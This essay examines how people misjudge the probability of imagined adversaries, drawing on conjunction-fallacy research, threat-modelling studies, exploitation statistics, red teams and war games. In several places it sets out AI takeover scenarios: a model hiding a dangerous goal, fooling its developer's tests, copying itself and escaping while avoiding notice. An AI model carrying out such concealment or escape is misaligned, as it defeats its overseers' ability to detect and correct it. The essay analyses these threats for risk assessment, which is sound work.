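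*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) reports an experiment on professional forecasters at a 1982 forecasting conference in Istanbul. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that, in the same year, the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. The typical estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together.

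Any future in which both events happen includes a suspension, so the second figure should not be higher. The invasion made the forecast more convincing because it gave the two governments a reason to break off relations. Forecasters in the first group had to think of a reason themselves, and many probably couldn't think of one that seemed good.

No forecaster saw both questions, so none contradicted themselves. Many people do contradict themselves in the better-known Linda problem. After reading that Linda is outspoken and cares about social justice, they say she is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. Some psychologists argue that this conjunction effect arises only because people misunderstand such questions, for example by taking "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. Cheng, Fong and colleagues repeated a well-known test of this dispute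 with 1,032 participants, each of whom saw only one version of the question. Their results for Linda supported the conjunction effect.

A survey of machine learning researchers produced a similar result about AI. In 2022, the research group AI Impacts asked some researchers for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Their median answer was 5%. It asked others for the probability that this would happen because people were unable to control advanced AI systems. Their median was 10%, even though the second question covers only some of the futures covered by the first. AI Impacts found the same two medians in its 2023 survey. Chance differences between the respondents could have contributed, especially as people like to answer in round numbers such as 5% and 10%. But the higher second median is what one would expect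 if naming a cause made the catastrophe easier to imagine.

### Long stories and many routes

Consider a takeover story with six steps. A company trains a model with a dangerous goal, the model hides it, the company's tests miss it, the model gets access to important systems, it copies itself elsewhere, and people fail to stop it. Suppose each step is 80% likely, given that the earlier ones have happened. Then the probability of the whole story is

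0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.26

So a story in which every step seems likely has only about a one in four chance of coming true. That chance depends heavily on the probability of each step, rising to 53% if each step is 90% likely and falling to 12% if each is 70% likely.

Many stories can lead to the same outcome. Suppose a catastrophe has ten independent routes, each with a 3% chance of happening. The chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%. Someone who examined the routes one at a time could correctly judge each improbable and still be wrong to dismiss the catastrophe.

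The routes to an AI catastrophe are probably not independent, which greatly affects the chance that at least one happens. Suppose ten routes all require an AI with a dangerous goal. There is a 10% chance that such an AI exists, and if it does, each route independently has a 30% chance of happening. Each route then has a 3% chance overall, and the chance that at least one happens is just under 10%. However many more routes people imagine, the total can't go above 10% unless some of them don't require such an AI.

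People tend to overestimate the chance that several likely events will all happen, and to underestimate the chance that at least one of several unlikely events will. Tversky and Kahneman, in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), describe an experiment by Maya Bar-Hillel in which people chose between bets on drawing coloured marbles from a bag, with each marble replaced before the next draw. Most people preferred a bet on drawing seven red marbles in a row from a bag that was 90% red (a 48% chance) to a bet on drawing one red marble from a bag that was half red (a 50% chance). They also preferred the single draw to a bet on getting at least one red marble in seven draws from a bag that was 10% red (a 52% chance). They seem to have started from the 90% or the 10% and adjusted too little, much as people do when they start from their own point of view to estimate someone else's. If so, people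 will overestimate the probability of a long story about an AI in which each step is likely, and underestimate the probability of an outcome that could come about in many unlikely ways.

Multiplying the chances of each step can also make an event seem too unlikely. In August 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave him a 50% chance at each stage and arrived at about 2%. Trump won the nomination. Yudkowsky uses this case as an example of what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. People who split an event into many steps may be reluctant to give any step a 95% chance, and may forget that success at one step often makes success at the next more likely. A candidate who is still ahead after four stages is probably stronger than he first looked. Similarly, an AI that has fooled a company's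 tests has shown that it is good at deception, which should raise the estimated chance that it will deceive people later. A single upset doesn't prove that 2% was wrong, but estimates made by multiplying the steps of an AI takeover story are worth checking for the same errors.

### Dividing up the possibilities

The way someone divides up the possibilities can also change their estimate. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explained this in 1994 with support theory, according to which people judge descriptions of events and not the events themselves. Each description has some amount of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of A rather than B is

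P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

where *s* is support. Splitting a description into parts, which they called unpacking, usually increases its total support, because it reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked or makes those possibilities more vivid.

Tversky and Koehler asked Stanford students how likely a randomly chosen American was to die from various causes. The average estimate for natural causes was 58%, but when students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the estimates added up to 73%. For unnatural causes, the estimate was 32%, and it rose to 53% when students judged accidents, homicide and other unnatural causes separately. More than nine in ten American deaths have natural causes, so judging the causes separately made the total for natural causes more accurate and the total for unnatural causes less accurate.

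Suppose someone thinking about the next 30 years of AI gives "disaster" a support of 10 and "no disaster" a support of 90. Thinking about specific disasters, such as takeover, engineered pandemics and automated war, doubles the support for disaster. Thinking about ways things could go well, such as companies fixing the problems, governments restricting the riskiest systems or progress slowing down, doubles the support for no disaster.

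| What the person unpacks | Support for disaster | Support for no disaster | Judged chance of disaster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| Only disaster | 20 | 90 | 18% |
| Only no disaster | 10 | 180 | 5% |
| Both | 20 | 180 | 10% |

These figures are invented, and support won't always double. But a workshop that spends all day on ways for an AI to win unpacks only the disaster, so its participants may raise their estimates of disaster even if they learn of no new evidence for it. A meeting where engineers list all their safeguards could have the opposite effect.

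Unpacking a category into untypical examples can lower its judged probability rather than raise it. In a 2004 study by Steven Sloman and colleagues, people thought death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease" less likely than death from disease. A list of obscure AI threats might therefore make AI seem less dangerous than a single general question would.

People also pay too little attention to what a list leaves out. In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches, for a car that won't start, and asked them to estimate how often each branch would be the cause. People who saw the full tree attributed about 8% of failures to "all other problems". A second group saw the tree without the starting system, the ignition system and vandalism, to which the first group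 had attributed about 39% in total. The second group should therefore have attributed about 47% to "all other problems", but attributed only 14%. Experienced mechanics also underestimated the missing causes, although they know far more about cars than anyone knows about future AI systems.

Working through scenarios can lead political experts to overestimate probabilities. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock describes exercises in which experts considered possible futures for Japan and for Canada, including the secession of Quebec. After imagining how each future might come about, the experts gave too many of them a high probability, so their estimates for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 100%. This effect was stronger among the experts Tetlock calls foxes, who draw on many ideas, than among the hedgehogs, who rely on one big idea, although the foxes forecast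 better in most of his other tests. The open-mindedness that makes someone good at thinking up AI scenarios may therefore also make them too ready to believe each one.

### Which AI threats are easy to picture

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) ran three experiments in which a total of 10,800 people read headlines about AI. Headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophic risks, but participants still worried more about immediate harms. The experiments don't isolate the effect of availability, because a headline can change someone's mind by giving them information as well as by giving them something to picture.

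The rest of the argument about AI is inference from research on other subjects. Garcia Jimenez, Mazzoni and D'Argembeau (2023) report that people believe more strongly that an imagined event will happen when it is easy to imagine and familiar from earlier thoughts. Films and novels about a machine that turns against its makers make a takeover by a single scheming AI both easy to imagine and familiar to people who know these stories. They may therefore overestimate this threat compared with others.

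Imagining oneself in the scene may strengthen the effect. In a Duke University study, some people imagined catching COVID-19 from a guest at a dinner party they hosted, while others imagined the same thing happening to a fictional character. Older adults saw a greater risk of transmission after imagining themselves as the host, according to Scimex's *Imagining yourself hosting a dinner party might help you better understand COVID-19*. The effect may be different for someone who imagines being a dangerous AI, because they imagine being the threat rather than its victim.

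Other harms don't come from a single AI carrying out a plan, so asking "what would I do if I were the AI?" won't reveal them. For example, thousands of companies might each hand a few more decisions to AI systems until nobody understands the whole arrangement well enough to change it. If people then judge the probability of this threat by how easily they can picture it, they will rate it too low. Like the branches missing from the fault tree, it will share the small probability they leave for "everything else".

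A takeover can also seem less likely than it is because it is hard to picture. Tversky and Kahneman expected people to dismiss an event if they couldn't think of a reasonable story that leads to it. Someone who can't see how software could defeat an army may therefore dismiss the possibility, although they have only learned that they can't think of a way. But the players in the rogue AI game expected the AI to win even though they couldn't say exactly how.

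Experience can also limit what people imagine. Tversky and Kahneman quote a 1962 study by Robert Kates, who found that people living on flood plains treated recent floods as an upper limit on the losses they needed to worry about. People who have seen AI systems cause only small, reversible harm may make the same mistake.

Tversky and Kahneman also suggested that a chess player's own plans come to mind more easily than the opponent's, so the player underestimates the opponent's initiative. They thought this might be why a mediocre player discovers so many new possibilities after switching sides. An engineer who normally thinks about defence could likewise discover new moves by taking the AI's side. But the engineer may then underestimate the defenders' initiative and picture them leaving the same monitoring in place while the AI adapts to it. If so, the exercise would help the engineer find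 threats but make each one look too likely to succeed.

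## Security data on imagined and real attackers

People who defend computers often imagine an attacker, and unlike people who imagine a future AI, they can later see what some real attackers did. Security software records millions of attacks, almost all by humans, so the data can't show what an AI would do. But they can show how much a sensible idea of an attacker can differ from real attackers.

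### "Think like an attacker"

Security experts often tell engineers to "think like an attacker" when they design software. Adam Shostack, who ran Microsoft's threat modelling process, reports in *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* that this advice meant nothing to many people at the company. They were reluctant to admit this because experts spoke as if thinking like an attacker came naturally.

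The Shostack + Friends blog post *Think Like An Attacker?* compares telling engineers to think like an attacker with telling people to think like a professional chef. Most people don't know how a chef plans a menu or cooks a hundred dinners in an hour, and most engineers know as little about what attackers want and how they spend their days. Someone told to think like a chef will probably imagine cooking at home on a larger scale, and an engineer told to think like an attacker may likewise project themselves into the role, imagining an engineer with bad intentions.

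A later Shostack + Friends post, *"Think Like an Attacker" is an opt-in mistake*, cites President Obama's remark that Libya was more divided along tribal lines than US analysts had expected. Shostack argues that if a government with a vast intelligence budget can misjudge a whole society, a software developer has little hope of predicting a foreign hacking unit. He still wants defenders to pay attention to what real attackers do, but he doesn't think they need to imagine being attackers.

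John Kelsey, a former security consultant, defended the advice in a comment on the Shostack + Friends post about chefs. He wrote that designers usually like their own system, so they look for reasons why it is secure. He often found major problems by asking a designer the questions that someone who wanted to break in would ask. The designer often had all the information needed to find the attack, and it came out at the second or third question.

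Kelsey's experience fits the suggestion that taking another's perspective makes people use what they already know. But it is one consultant's recollection, and the person asking the questions was an expert on attacks, whereas Shostack was worried about engineers who have no such expert to help them.

### Starting from a diagram

Shostack's alternative begins with the engineers' own design, which they do know. Yskout, Heyman and colleagues (2020), in *Threat modeling*, list the four questions he wants engineers to answer: what they are building, what can go wrong, what they will do about it, and whether they did a good enough job.

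At Microsoft, engineers first draw a diagram of how data moves through the system. It shows running programs, stored data, the flows between them, and the people and outside systems that the engineers don't control. They also mark trust boundaries, where one side has more privileges than the other. Then they check each piece of the diagram for the kinds of threat that tend to affect it. There are six kinds, and their initials spell STRIDE.

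| Kind of threat | What happens | Where engineers look for it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spoofing | Someone passes as another user or program | Outside parties, programs |
| Tampering | Someone changes data or code without permission | Programs, stored data, data flows |
| Repudiation | Someone can deny having done something | Outside parties, programs, stored logs |
| Information disclosure | Someone sees what they shouldn't | Programs, stored data, data flows |
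| Denial of service | Legitimate users lose access | Programs, stored data, data flows |
| Elevation of privilege | Someone gains powers they shouldn't have | Programs |

With a newspaper's subscriber list, for example, an engineer asks whether anyone could alter it, read it or make it unavailable, and doesn't have to decide who would want to.

Unlike imagination, the method also draws on evidence. It came out of an analysis by two of Shostack's colleagues of reported vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker could use. Relying on past reports is also a weakness, since a list based on past problems at Microsoft may not suit another company or a new kind of system. When a reviewer asked for evidence that the approach was the right one, Shostack answered that he claimed only that it was useful.

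### What these methods find and miss

Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen published the first quantitative test of STRIDE in *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*. Over two years, ten teams of master's students used STRIDE to analyse a digital publishing system for newspapers. Two experts then marked each team's list of threats.

| Team | Correct threats | Incorrect threats | Missed threats | Precision | Coverage |
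| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average of the ten | 21 | 5 | 39 | 81% | 36% |
| Highest coverage | 53 | 15 | 2 | 78% | 96% |
| Lowest coverage | 8 | 7 | 52 | 53% | 13% |

In a third year, four more teams analysed a version of the system that already had some protections. Their precision was 76% and their coverage 31%. In all, 57 students took part.

Most of the threats the students listed were correct, but they missed about two-thirds of those they could have found. They rated the steps as easy or of normal difficulty, and later discussions at their exams showed that they had no idea how much they had missed. Teams that spent more hours on the task did not find more correct threats.

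These figures measure how closely the students agreed with the experts, not how well they predicted attacks, because nobody attacked the system. The experts decided which threats in a published catalogue applied, and counted a threat as correct only if it matched an entry. The students worked from the same catalogue, so they missed threats mainly because there were so many to work through. A team that thought of a real danger outside the catalogue would have lost precision for it.

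The third-year teams also wrote security requirements before and after using STRIDE. Beforehand, all four neglected how the system should check users' identities, although their instructions had told them to cover it. Afterwards they covered it in detail, and often added that the system should prove its own identity to customers. A second look might have helped even without the checklist, but no group tried that. Still, a prompt about each part of a system seems to bring up things that a general instruction doesn't.

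The exact form of the checklist may matter less. In *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, Mbaka and Tuma (2022) had 45 students analyse a home monitoring system either one element at a time or one interaction at a time. The researchers found no significant difference in precision or in correct threats per hour, but they couldn't show that the two variants were equally good.

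What people consider first seems to matter more. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2019) reports an industrial case study in which participants who used a technique that puts risk first found twice as many high-priority threats as those who left risk until last. The risk-first participants also wrote detailed attack scenarios and discussed whether each was feasible. The others found more medium- and low-priority threats and finished early.

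*Hybrid Threat Modeling Method* (Mead, Shull and colleagues, 2020) reports the comparison closest to the question of imagining an adversary. Teams analysed an aircraft maintenance system and a swarm of drones using one of three methods: STRIDE, persona non grata or Security Cards. In persona non grata, a team invents particular people who would misuse the system, gives them motives and skills, and works out what they would do. Security Cards uses a deck of cards to prompt brainstorming about attackers and their methods.

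Teams that invented attackers reported few false threats and tended to agree with each other, but they found only some kinds of threat. Teams that used the cards found almost every kind but also reported many false threats. STRIDE teams reported few false threats, but their lists varied with the members' backgrounds. The agreement among teams that invented attackers could easily have been mistaken for completeness, since teams that picture the same sort of villain will overlook the same threats.

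### Attackers who avoid extra work

These studies all compare one set of human judgements with another, but *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) compares an assumption about attackers with records of attacks.

Official advice to fix every severe flaw assumes that an attacker who can exploit a vulnerability eventually will. This assumption goes back to a tradition in cryptography of designing systems to withstand anything an adversary might do. People who ask what they would do as an AI often make a similar assumption, because imagining a plan is easy and the imagined AI never has to decide whether the plan is worth the effort.

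Real attackers do have to decide. Turning a vulnerability into an exploit, a working means of attack, takes time and skill, while using an existing exploit again costs very little. Allodi and colleagues describe the number of machines that an attacker's present exploits can still reach as

N(t) = N × θ × e^(−λt)

where *N* is the total number of machines, θ (theta) is the share that the exploits worked on at the start, and λ (lambda) is the speed at which owners install patches, the updates that fix the flaws. Suppose an exploit works on 400,000 machines, and each month owners patch a tenth of those still open. A year later it still works on about 113,000, so the attacker may have no reason to write another.

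A second exploit is worth even less if it targets the same version of the same program. It opens machines that the first one already opens. Allodi and colleagues therefore predict that mass attackers, who go after large numbers of machines and don't much care whose they are, will

- mostly use one vulnerability per software version,
- choose vulnerabilities that are easy to exploit, and
- be slow to add new ones.

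They tested this on more than two million records, collected in July 2013, of attacks that the security company Symantec had detected on its customers' computers. They looked at pairs of attacks on similar machines and checked whether the second attack used the same vulnerability as the first.

For every type of software studied, the second attack usually used the same exploit as the first. Even when the two attacks were 1,000 days apart, about 20% of pairs used the same exploit. Attacks on a second vulnerability in the same version were expected to be the rarest, and for browser plug-ins they were. For office software, attackers didn't move to a new vulnerability at all. For servers, the data weren't enough to separate attacks on a second vulnerability in the same version from attacks on a vulnerability in a different version.

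The Internet Explorer data seemed to contradict the prediction, but only because of a single pair of flaws. The two were so alike that the attack code for one was little more than a rearranged copy of the code for the other. The argument about attackers' effort allows for a second exploit that takes almost no effort, and without that pair the data matched the predicted order. But the three researchers found this explanation after seeing the result, so it is weaker support than a prediction made in advance.

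The evidence that attackers prefer easy vulnerabilities is less direct. It comes from a statistical model of how many machines each pair of attacks reached, and the model explains only about a tenth of the variation. Allodi and colleagues also admit that other causes could produce the same pattern. There may be only a few people who can write good exploits, all of them busy, or criminals may struggle to find reliable suppliers. In either case, most attackers would use far fewer flaws than an all-powerful attacker would.

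### How few known flaws attackers use

*Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (Mell and Spring, 2025), a paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), cites a study in which only 5% of published vulnerabilities showed signs of use by attackers. Companies fix about 16% of their vulnerabilities in a month, which would be enough to cover that 5% if they knew which ones to fix.

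Mell and Spring also made their own estimate. They started from the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), a machine learning model that gives the chance that security companies will see attackers use a particular vulnerability in the next 30 days. For a series of 30-day periods with chances *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, they calculate

P(attackers have used it by now) ≥ 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

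One flaw in a website plug-in never scored above 16% in any period, but over 20 periods its total chance came to 70%.

Adding up these chances gives an expected share of 1.5% for vulnerabilities published since March 2023, 4.7% for those published since February 2022, and 14.6% for all vulnerabilities on record. Attackers have had more time to exploit older flaws, but the estimates for those flaws are less reliable. Allodi and colleagues cite research with a lower figure, which found that mass attacks on web users concentrated on about 100 of 50,000 known vulnerabilities, or 0.2%. The 5% figure is therefore a rough guide that depends on who is observing the attacks and for how long.

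Security companies often choose what to fix by severity, a score from 0 to 10 that reflects how easy a flaw is to exploit and how much damage it allows. Severity is a poor guide to what attackers do. Cyentia's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild*, a study made with security vendors including Tenable, reports that fixing everything with a score of 9 or more would have covered 37% of the risk from exploited flaws. The same amount of work guided by EPSS would have covered 93%. Vendors build EPSS into their products, so they have an interest in this result, but Allodi and colleagues also cite earlier research that found little correlation between severity and attacks.

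A severity score roughly measures how well an attack would work, while EPSS is trained on data about what attackers have done. People who imagine an AI's plan usually judge it as a severity score would, by whether it would succeed. If they think it would, it feels likely to them that somebody would try it.

### What exploitation rates leave out

Researchers publish a vulnerability because they have found a flaw, and few of them are predicting that anyone will use it. The 95% that attackers have ignored are mostly real flaws, so the 5% figure does not measure the precision of imagined attacks. To measure that, someone would have to collect scenarios that people wrote down in advance and see which ones happened.

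It is also reasonable to design for the worst case. Engineers designing an encryption system assume an all-powerful attacker to protect users from people whose motives and methods nobody has thought of, not because they expect such an attacker to appear. The assumption causes trouble when a company with 1,000 known flaws and time to fix 160 treats every possible attack as equally likely.

Defenders' actions also affect the attack data. If companies rush to patch the most severe flaws, attackers may ignore those flaws because few unpatched machines remain. Severity would then seem to predict attacks less well than it would if nobody had acted on it.

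Some attacks never enter the record. Symantec's software recorded attacks that matched a known pattern, and Mell and Spring say they can only estimate exploitation that somebody observed. Careful attackers are the least likely to appear in such data, which matters a great deal because the kind of AI that people worry about most would try to avoid notice.

The largest gap is that Allodi and colleagues' model leaves out targeted attackers, such as skilled groups that spend months on one government or company. These groups carry out a small fraction of attacks, but they can study a target, find flaws that nobody else knows about and adapt each step to it. They also need only one way in, so a company with many flaws can be at serious risk even if each flaw is unlikely to let them in. An AI trying to escape from its developer would probably resemble a targeted attacker more than a criminal who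 sends the same attack to a million strangers.

### Has AI made exploits cheaper?

Allodi and colleagues' data come from a time when people wrote exploits by hand. The all-powerful attacker is a special case of their model, in which a new exploit takes no effort to write. If AI can write exploits with little effort, imagined attackers who use every opening become more realistic.

Exploiting flaws has probably become easier, at least once they are public. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing how fast people discover and exploit vulnerabilities. According to *Google* (Greig, 2026), a news report on that study, attackers used 141 vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, a rise of about two-thirds in the monthly rate. Google sells security services,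 as do the other companies that produced most of the 2026 figures.

Google's analysts attribute the rise mainly to attackers quickly turning serious, published flaws into exploits, rather than to a surge in previously unknown flaws. They think attackers may be using language models to work out what a patch fixes. Amazon's security chief, CJ Moses, is more definite. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), an investment firm's newsletter, quotes him as writing that AI makes it cheaper to turn a patch or a warning into a working exploit.

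Ezra and Zhang also describe an attack that fits the model's special case well. At the end of August 2026, one person directed a few hundred AI agents at print-management software, using two flaws that had been public for four days. The agents went from nothing to their first real victim in under four hours. The security company GreyNoise eventually counted 395 victims in 48 countries, about half of them schools. The agents ran on a cheap model that anyone can download. The attack shows that a single attacker no longer needs months or a team, though one case can't show how common such attacks are.

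Attackers' speed seems to have changed most. *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) takes its headline figure from a report by the security company Rapid7 on the third quarter of 2026. In Cyentia's older data, the median was 139 days. The two figures may not be comparable, because a count based on recent flaws would leave out those that attackers first use months later. Even so, the prediction that attackers are slow to adopt new exploits now looks the weakest of the three.

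The prediction that attackers ignore most flaws has held up better. Monthly disclosures of new vulnerabilities doubled between January and August 2026, from about 5,000 to more than 10,700, so the 141 that Google saw attackers use were well under 1% of the new ones. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports a similar figure, 1%, for flaws that AI had found. It also reports that a researcher at the security company VulnCheck thinks AI has so far helped people find flaws more than exploit them. The 1% is close to Mell and Spring's 1.5% for recent flaws of all kinds, so there is no sign that attackers are especially uninterested in flaws found by AI. It will probably rise as the flaws age.

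Even with cheap exploits, attackers still have to choose targets, make money from them and avoid arrest. An AI acting on its own would face different constraints, such as limited computing power or the risk that its developers notice. Someone who imagines being that AI should consider these constraints before assuming that it would try everything.

### Professional red teams

Most engineers may be unable to think like an attacker, but some people do it as a job, and imagining an adversary should work for them if it works for anyone. A red team attacks its own side, or a client, to find weaknesses. In a penetration test, such people try to break into a computer system with the owner's permission.

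The largest experiment on such professionals is probably the Tularosa study of 2018, in which 138 red teamers spent two days trying to break into a network. According to the summary in *Discovering Cognitive Biases in Cyber Attackers' Network Exploitation Activities* (Aggarwal, Venkatesan and colleagues, 2024), deception by the defenders left the red teamers frustrated, confused and doubtful of themselves. Later analyses of the data found signs that the red teamers sought evidence confirming their beliefs and stuck too closely to first impressions.

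Aggarwal and colleagues ran a small exercise with six people from a security company. When the participants could use either a reliable tool that took some effort to set up or a ready-made one that rarely worked, they chose the ready-made one about 77% of the time. The researchers call this a bias, although it may have been a reasonable way to save effort if failure had few consequences. Either way, an analyst who imagined the best plan would have predicted their choice incorrectly. Six people are too few to establish how often this happens, but their behaviour fits the work-averse model.

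Neither study examined whether red teams find the right weaknesses, but a study of a student competition comes closer. *Examining Penetration Tester Behavior in the Collegiate Penetration Testing Competition* (Meyers, Almassari and colleagues, 2022) followed ten teams that had 13 hours to find flaws in identical copies of a fictional bank's network. All the teams had qualified through regional contests.

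Together the ten teams reported 37 different vulnerabilities. All ten found the same two, while another 16 were each found by only one team. The average team found about ten, or 26% of the combined list, and the best found 18. True coverage was probably lower still, because the list omits any flaws that every team missed, and Meyers and colleagues didn't know how many the organisers had planted. Ecologists estimate how many species a survey missed by counting those seen only once or twice. Applying one of their standard formulas to the 16 flaws found by one team and the 7 found by two suggests that at least another 16 or so went unreported.

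One skilled team will therefore miss many of a system's flaws, and several independent teams will find many more. These results are weaker evidence of what criminals would do, because the students had permission to be there, started with access to the network and had no need to hide. They were also told to find as many flaws as possible, whereas a thief needs only one that leads to the money.

Penetration testers may still work much as criminals do. Meyers and colleagues cite evidence that the two groups follow a similar process to find flaws. *Understanding Hackers' Work* (Happe and Cito, 2023), an interview study of 12 professional testers, cites analyses in which criminal groups such as ransomware gangs do a subset of what red teams do. If that is right, red teams would have good coverage of criminals' methods but lower precision, since they also try things that criminals don't bother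 with. But Happe and Cito interviewed only people who work within the law, and they knew of no earlier research on how testers choose which attacks to try.

None of these studies compares a red team's predictions for an organisation with later attacks on it, so the evidence that professionals can forecast attackers is mostly indirect. Red teams' findings may still be useful to the people who fix the flaws.

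Such a check would be hard to run. Clients hire red teams to find flaws they can repair, and once a flaw is repaired, nobody can observe whether an attacker would have used it. Companies also seldom publish the results, and many never learn how an intruder got in. A researcher could instead collect red teams' reports from many similar companies and have the teams rank their findings by how likely criminals were to use them. The researcher could then compare the rankings with break-ins at companies that hadn't yet made the repairs.

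## War games and intelligence estimates

Armed forces assigned people to play the enemy long before companies hired hackers to attack their own networks. They usually do this in war games, where players make decisions for the sides in an imaginary conflict and then deal with the results. Some games were about wars that later took place, so historians can compare what the players imagined with what happened.

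### What other players add

In a typical war game, one team, usually called Blue, plays its own country, and another, Red, plays the enemy. Each team chooses its moves without seeing the other's. An umpire decides what the moves achieve, with the help of rules, dice or a computer model, and tells each team only what it could plausibly know. Then both teams move again.

Someone who imagines a conflict alone plays Blue, Red and the umpire at once. They know Red's plan when they choose Blue's reply, so no move can surprise them. In a war game, other people play Red and try to win, so they look for what Blue has failed to prepare for. This resembles simulated interaction, which beat solitary forecasting in Green's studies. However, armed forces run many war games to train officers rather than to forecast.

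The economist Thomas Schelling, who ran crisis games for US officials during the Cold War, gave the best-known argument for involving other people. In *The Role of War Games and Exercises* (1987), he wrote that nobody, however hard they think, can "draw up a list of things that would never occur to him". Someone else may think of those things. The ten teams of student penetration testers showed this advantage, since 16 flaws were each found by only one team.

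Schelling's argument is about the range of possible moves a war game can reveal. When Red surprises Blue, Blue learns what an enemy could do, but not whether the real enemy would do it. A group can also share blind spots, especially if its members went to the same staff college.

The umpire has to imagine things too. In May 1942 Japanese officers rehearsed their coming attack on Midway, a US-held atoll in the Pacific. According to a memoir by Mitsuo Fuchida and Masatake Okumiya, a dice roll gave American bombers based on the atoll nine hits, enough to sink two Japanese aircraft carriers. Admiral Matome Ugaki, running the game, cut the hits to three, which sank one carrier, and that carrier later returned to the game. His ruling on the bombers was realistic, since planes based on Midway didn't hit a single carrier in the real battle. People often tell this as a story about wishful thinking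 because Japan lost four carriers, but dive bombers from American carriers did that damage.

### Games about wars that happened

Between the world wars, officers at the US Naval War College played hundreds of games, many simulating a war with Japan, using model ships on a large gridded floor. In early games, the American side often sent its fleet straight across the Pacific to rescue the Philippines, and arrived with damaged ships and nowhere to repair them. Players came to favour a slower advance that captured islands for use as bases. The navy's planners adopted a similar strategy, and the United States fought much of the real war this way. The games probably contributed to this change, but historians also credit planners in Washington and exercises with real ships.

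In 1960, Admiral Chester Nimitz, who had commanded the US Pacific Fleet, told the college where he had once studied that nothing in the war had surprised him except the kamikaze attacks, in which Japanese pilots deliberately crashed their planes into ships. He made this claim 15 years after the war, and it overstates how much the games had covered. In August 1942, for example, Japanese cruisers sank four Allied heavy cruisers in one night off Savo Island, with torpedoes whose range American officers had badly underestimated. The claim also leaves out the games' precision, since the hundreds of games produced a great many events that never happened, including battles against Britain.

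The war games may have missed kamikaze attacks because of a failure of perspective-taking, since an American officer playing Japan was unlikely to order his pilots to die. But Japan adopted the tactic in late 1944, when it had few trained pilots left and ordinary attacks were failing. Players in the 1930s would have had to reach that situation in a game before anyone could think of the tactic.

Officials had a warning about Vietnam from the SIGMA games, which the US Joint Chiefs of Staff organised in the 1960s. In SIGMA II-64, played in September 1964 with senior officials taking part, the team playing the United States bombed North Vietnam to make it stop supporting the insurgents in the South. The team playing North Vietnam kept up its support, and the US team was drawn towards a ground war. The United States began sustained bombing in March 1965, North Vietnam didn't give in, and by the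 end of that year more than 180,000 American troops were in the South.

Officials made little use of this result. George Ball, the second-ranking official at the State Department, cited the game in an October 1964 memo that questioned the case for bombing, but he lost the argument. H. R. McMaster's history *Dereliction of Duty* (1997) treats the episode as a warning that leaders ignored. Still, Red's players were Americans giving their opinion of what North Vietnam would do. They were right, but a sceptic in 1964 could reasonably have asked what they based that opinion on.

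Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded Red in Millennium Challenge 2002, an exercise that cost about $250 million. He sent orders by motorcycle courier so that Blue couldn't intercept them, then attacked Blue's fleet with a mass of missiles and small boats. In the computer model, the attack sank 16 ships, including an aircraft carrier. The organisers refloated the fleet and restricted what Red could do, and Van Riper gave up his command in protest. The organisers later acknowledged in their own report that these restrictions had ended up scripting the outcome.

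The organisers had some excuse for their decision, because thousands of real troops were waiting to carry out their part of the exercise. Defenders of the decision also said that the model had put the ships unrealistically close to shore. When the United States invaded Iraq the following March, Iraq made no comparable attack on the fleet. Red's attack still gave the navy a possible weakness to investigate, even though it didn't predict the next war. By restricting Red, the organisers gave up the chance to learn what else Van Riper might have found.

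US intelligence agencies correctly predicted Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and they had satellite images and secret sources to go on, not just imagination. But many Western officials expected a quick Russian victory. General Mark Milley, the most senior US officer, reportedly told members of Congress that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours. Russian forces never took the city and withdrew from the area within six weeks. In a 2024 review of such forecasts, Eliot Cohen and Phillips O'Brien argue that low expectations of Ukraine made Western governments slower to send heavy weapons.

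A team at Marine Corps University ran a war game of Russia's invasion of Ukraine shortly before it began. On 2 March, a week into the war, the team's members reported that their game had resembled the slow, costly Russian advance of the first days. They may well have had the better forecast, but a team whose players had captured Kyiv on the third day would have had much less reason to publish.

### Assuming that the enemy thinks as you do

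French intelligence had doubted that Russia would invade Ukraine. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, told *Le Monde* in March 2022 that his country's services had expected the conquest to have a monstrous cost and thought Russia had other options. They were right about the cost, but wrongly assumed that Russia's leaders also saw it and would weigh it as the French did.

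Intelligence analysts use the term "mirror imaging" for the error of assuming that an adversary reasons as they do. Richards Heuer, a former CIA officer, warns in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) that analysts often fall back on it when they lack information. It is a form of self-projection, though analysts may project the habits of a whole government as well as their own.

The standard example is an estimate of 19 September 1962 on the Soviet military build-up in Cuba. US analysts considered whether the Soviet Union might station missiles there that could reach the United States. They saw that this would give the Soviets a considerable military advantage, but judged it unlikely because it would be a much greater risk than Soviet leaders had taken before. The first of these missiles had already arrived, and an American spy plane photographed the launch sites on 14 October.

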